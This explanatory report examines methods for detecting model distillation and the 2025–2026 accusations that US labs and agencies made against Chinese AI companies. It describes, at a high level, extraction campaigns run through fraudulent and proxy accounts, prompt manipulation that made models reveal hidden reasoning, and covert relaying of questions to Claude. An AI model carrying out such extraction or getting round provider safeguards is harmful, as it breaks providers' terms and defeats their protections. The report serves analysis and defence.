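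Chatbot text on the web contaminates a model mainly during pretraining, so the best baseline is the suspect model's own base model, just before fine-tuning. If a teacher's influence appears only after that point, it did not come from the original web crawl. If the base model already shows it, the investigator should check whether other base models trained on web text from the same period show as much.

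Two models may resemble each other because both learned from a third. Rawat and colleagues suspect this of R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-OSS, which might all have been influenced by o1. An audit should therefore include the third model and its other known students as candidate teachers. The suspect model should then resemble its suspected teacher more than it resembles the other candidates, and that teacher must have existed before the suspect model's training ended. If the resemblance might come from shared weights, comparing the weights can settle whether it does.

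Many developers use more than one teacher model. Among the generators, filters and judges that ModSleuth traced, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct appeared 70 times, R1 43 times and GPT-4.1 32 times. To detect several teachers, an investigator could train shadow students on each teacher alone and on mixtures of them, then see which group the suspect model most resembles. This would also show how small a teacher's share of the training data can be before the test misses it.

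Capable models increasingly give the same answers without copying. *Forty Questions* cites a survey that put 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a color", to 105 models, which mostly agreed with one another. Shared answers are useful evidence of copying when the suspect and its alleged teacher depart from the consensus in the same way, as when most models answer "lavender" and these two repeatedly answer "petrichor". An investigator needs independent models of similar age and ability to judge how often that happens by chance. The investigator also needs known students of the teacher, because a student may not inherit such quirks at all.

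## Accusations against named developers and the evidence offered

The companies that accused rivals in 2025 and 2026 began with their own records of who had sent requests to their models, when and from where, whereas auditors begin with a released model and look for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs. The companies have published summaries of their records but hardly any of the records themselves.

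### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The first big dispute concerned DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. TechInformed reports that OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after R1's release. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models but did not publish it.

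OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to a US House committee on February 12, 2026. It accused DeepSeek employees of writing programs to collect the outputs of US models for distillation, and of routing requests through third parties to hide their source. These claims are about how DeepSeek obtained the outputs, and the passages that Just Security and TechInformed quote do not connect any outputs to a particular DeepSeek model.

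DeepSeek's researchers had already denied that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though the company conceded that pages in its pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Both the denial and the accusation could be true if DeepSeek's staff collected OpenAI's outputs but used them for a different model, or only to compare with their own model's answers. Tests of R1 have not settled the matter.

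### Google and Anthropic in February 2026

Google reported around the same time that it had disrupted attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. TechInformed's account of the disclosure names no developer, so outsiders cannot tell from it which released model to examine.

Anthropic was more specific. On February 23 it accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is a request and the model's reply.)

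| Company | Exchanges | Grounds that Anthropic gave for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised requests, shared payment methods, details in the requests that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request details, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

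Anthropic also cited matching internet addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It published an approximation of one prompt, but no logs and no test of a released model. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its article.

### What request logs can show

A single prompt sent to collect training data usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might want. Anthropic became suspicious because it received tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

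If 300 accounts under different names share four payment cards, become inactive at the same moments and send the same prompt with small changes, one group probably controls them. That group may be a reseller. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so people there often use proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and pass on requests from many customers. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Shared cards and addresses can therefore identify the reseller without identifying the company that wanted the answers.

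Details that match a laboratory's staff are better evidence of who was behind the requests, but they still leave some doubt about whether the employees were working on a model or just using Claude to write code.

The logs also don't show what the customer did with a reply after it left the provider's server. The customer may have trained a model on it, used it to evaluate a model, shown it to someone else or thrown it away. Rawat and colleagues changed their student models' style with about 1,000 examples. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far more than that, so all three companies had enough material to train on, but this doesn't show that they did.

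Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Such grades would probably leave no trace of Claude's style in the finished model, so this kind of use would be hard to confirm from that model alone.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so this was the case in which Anthropic came closest to following the whole process. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. This is consistent with trying to copy the best available model, but ordinary customers also switch to better models. Anthropic could have recorded what it expected MiniMax's model to learn before the release and tested the model afterward, but its February post reports no such experiment.

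Anthropic also had a policy interest in the accusation, arguing in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. According to TechInformed, Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have published the post partly to build this case. Such a motive is a reason to want someone outside Anthropic to examine the logs, though it does not make them wrong.

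### Alibaba and the claim about Kimi K3

In an April memo that ASIS International quotes, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from US models.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Piyush Sharma, who runs a security company, told CyberScoop that with so many exchanges "the goal was clearly replication". The volume, about 640,000 exchanges a day, makes casual use unlikely. But a company that passed its own customers' questions to Claude could also reach that number, and Anthropic later accused two other companies of doing this.

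The argument over Moonshot's Kimi K3 began on July 22, a week after the model's launch, when Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had carried out large-scale, covert distillation of US models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that US officials accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The entry's AI-generated summary presents both allegations as established violations, although it cites only the accusation.

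In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports researchers' complaints that officials had given no justification for the claim. Some researchers pointed to technical innovations in K3, and others argued that copyright does not protect a model's outputs, so using them is not theft. This legal objection would not show that K3 was independent of Claude.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, because nobody pretrains such a model in two weeks. But Moonshot could still have fine-tuned a nearly finished model on Fable's answers within days, or trained it on answers from older Claude models for months beforehand.

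Fable may have been released before July 1. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, mentions that US export controls temporarily curbed access to Anthropic's most advanced models. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, access was withdrawn on June 12 and restored on July 1. If Fable was one of those models, Moonshot might have collected some of its answers before June 12.

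*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US policy group SCSP, gives Fable 5 a score of 163 and K3 a score of 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. SCSP generally supports the accusations but acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation.

### The US agencies' advisory

On September 8, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) repeated the claim about K3 and accused five other companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from US models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

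For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the source models, the abilities targeted and the approximate period. They do not explain how they traced the requests to the companies or determined that the outputs were used in training. They may have intelligence they cannot publish, but without it outsiders have to take the central claims on trust.

The dates are easier to check. The agencies write that DeepSeek used twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek revised V3 several times and R1 once during 2025, so the table compares the source models' release dates with those of both the original and later versions of V3 and R1.

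| Source model listed for DeepSeek | Public release | First DeepSeek version that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Revised V3 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Revised R1 (May 28, 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | Revised R1, with six days to spare |
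| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 21, 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the names of any OpenAI models. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or to the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

At least eight of the twelve models therefore came out after the original R1 and cannot have contributed to it. All of them could have contributed to some later version of V3, if the agencies meant the whole series. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, so either the list or the stated period is wrong. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the model people most often suspect R1 of imitating. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the only listed models definitely available in time for the original R1, do not write long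 reasoning traces before they answer.

Some other accusations have similar problems. The agencies write that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim could be true only of a later update to M2. The models Moonshot is accused of using include GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it would not require fake accounts or reveal anything proprietary.

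These errors suggest that the agencies combined evidence about different versions and periods without distinguishing them, so the advisory is a poor basis for claims about any single model. The errors do not show that the companies are innocent.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. Scale alone cannot support that inference. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of another model's answers would equal only 0.07% of that. A small amount of fine-tuning text can have a large effect, but measuring that effect would require comparing models trained with and without the text.

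### Anthropic's September disclosures

Two days later, Anthropic published Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese companies. It gives these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
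| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies by how heavily they used Claude. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. Alibaba's figure overlaps with the 28.8 million exchanges in the June accusation, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

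The new allegations cover more of the training process than those of February. Anthropic states that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also reports that SenseTime, one of the two companies without a total, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's records could contain direct evidence of how SenseTime used the answers it collected, including whether it trained on them, because SenseTime would have had to describe the work to Claude. Anthropic has not published the relevant conversations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they identify the model being trained.

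The totals are also an imperfect measure of how much each company trained on. A company may discard many of the answers or use them for other purposes, so its total could be too high. SenseTime's total could be too low, because it bought conversations that resellers had saved from other people's use of Claude, and these would appear in the logs under accounts with no connection to SenseTime.

Anthropic's report fits poorly with the agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic writes that the campaigns it attributed since February targeted its Opus-class models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. The vast majority of the Moonshot requests that Anthropic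 examined most closely went to Opus.

The published evidence that Moonshot collected answers from Opus is much stronger than the evidence that it collected them from Fable. Moonshot might have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller, or the agencies might have information that Anthropic left out. The published evidence doesn't show how much K3 learned from either model.

### When the suspect passes questions to the source

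Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding some Kimi customers' questions to Claude and returning Claude's replies as if they were Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so no single account would have stood out by volume. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training and that DeepSeek relayed requests in a similar way.

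Relaying can mislead anyone who tests a chatbot from outside. A relayed answer has all of Claude's habits, mistakes and preferred words because Claude wrote it, so the service would look like a perfect surrogate even if its developer had never trained a model on Claude's outputs. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that a customer who judges Kimi by such answers is partly judging Claude.

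The problem is worse if a service relays only some requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek selected these requests from users who reached its models through certain coding tools. An investigator might therefore see Claude's answers through one of those tools but only DeepSeek's own on the ordinary chat page. If a service relayed 5% of requests at random, an investigator who sent 20 prompts would have a 36% chance of receiving no relayed answers. With thousands of prompts, the relayed answers would shift the average towards Claude, much as partial imitation of Claude would.

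When the developer has published the weights, investigators can check whether the online service is relaying questions to Claude. They can run the model on their own computers, where it has no access to Claude, and compare it with the online service. If the online service resembles Claude but the downloaded model does not, relaying is the more likely explanation. If both resemble Claude, the resemblance is in the weights. Using the published weights also guards against accidental mix-ups, since investigators know exactly which version they are testing.

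For a closed model, examining answers one at a time can help distinguish relaying from training. Relaying should produce some answers entirely in Claude's style and others that are not, whereas training should leave a weaker resemblance across many answers. A watermark would make the difference clearer, because a long answer from a watermarked Claude model should carry the mark at full strength, while a student model's answer would carry at most a faint trace. A provider could also send distinctive questions to the suspected service and check its own logs for them. These checks are inferences from how the tests work, and Anthropic has not described using them.

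Relaying also makes the request logs harder to interpret. Anthropic counts 23 million exchanges as distillation by Moonshot, but Moonshot may have sent some of them only to serve customers. If the ten-day rate was typical, relayed requests would make up about an eighth of the total.

### OpenAI and people linked to Moonshot

OpenAI made a further accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It described a campaign in which operators manipulated conversations to make its models reveal reasoning that is normally hidden from customers. The operators did not break into any database.

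Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it recorded 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it did not know whether all the activity was connected.

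OpenAI gave no technical grounds for naming Moonshot, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Its published attribution is therefore weaker than Anthropic's in February, which described the kinds of evidence used. The similar prompts suggest that the users shared a method, but they could have learned it from each other. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group had found it by then.

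The campaign is also little evidence of how K3 was trained. It peaked more than a week after K3's launch, so most of what the operators collected could have helped only a later model.

### How China and the companies replied

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the US advisory. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the alleged relaying and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. A company may have legal or commercial reasons to say nothing, so silence is not an admission. But the companies have not offered their training records, which could best refute the accusations.

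The Chinese government has replied more fully. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the US claims unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use, and that the US was applying a double standard to suppress competitors. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July it had also said that many US companies had used Chinese models for distillation.

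The ministry is right that distillation is common practice. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses it to improve its own models. But Anthropic complains of false identities and broken terms, and a company can be guilty of both while using an ordinary technique. The ministry's stronger argument is that the accusations lack a factual basis, since the accusers have published so little that the accused would struggle to rebut particular claims. Resolving these disputes would require a neutral examiner with access to both the provider's logs and the developer's training records, and so far none of them has had one.

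### What a finding could be used for

The evidence needed depends on the penalty. The US Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company by adding it to the Entity List. According to Just Security, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. Documented use of thousands of fraudulent accounts might meet that standard, even without proof that a particular model was trained on the answers obtained through them. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and moving on to financial sanctions if the companies do not change their behaviour. It also acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a company gained from distillation.

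Criminal charges for unauthorised access would also depend mainly on how someone got into the service. Trade-secret claims are less certain because courts have not yet decided whether a model's collected outputs can be a trade secret. Copyright is of little help because the US Copyright Office holds that protection requires a human author, and lawyers cited by TechInformed doubt that a company owns the copyright in its model's answers.

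The remaining legal claim is breach of contract. If a laboratory opened accounts under false names, the provider can argue that the laboratory broke its terms, but a laboratory that bought saved conversations from a reseller may never have accepted those terms. To get a court to stop the sale of a particular model, the provider would presumably also have to show that the model was trained on the provider's answers, which it cannot do from the logs alone.

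Companies can act against suspected distillers without going to court or accusing anyone. The US agencies advise them to subtly alter the answers they give these customers, to make the answers less useful for training. This could harm many honest customers if the detection is not very accurate. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 25,000 of which are collecting answers for a rival, and its detector flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 24,750 accounts correctly and 99,750 wrongly. About four out of five flagged customers would be innocent, and because the changes are meant to be subtle, they might not notice that their answers had become worse.
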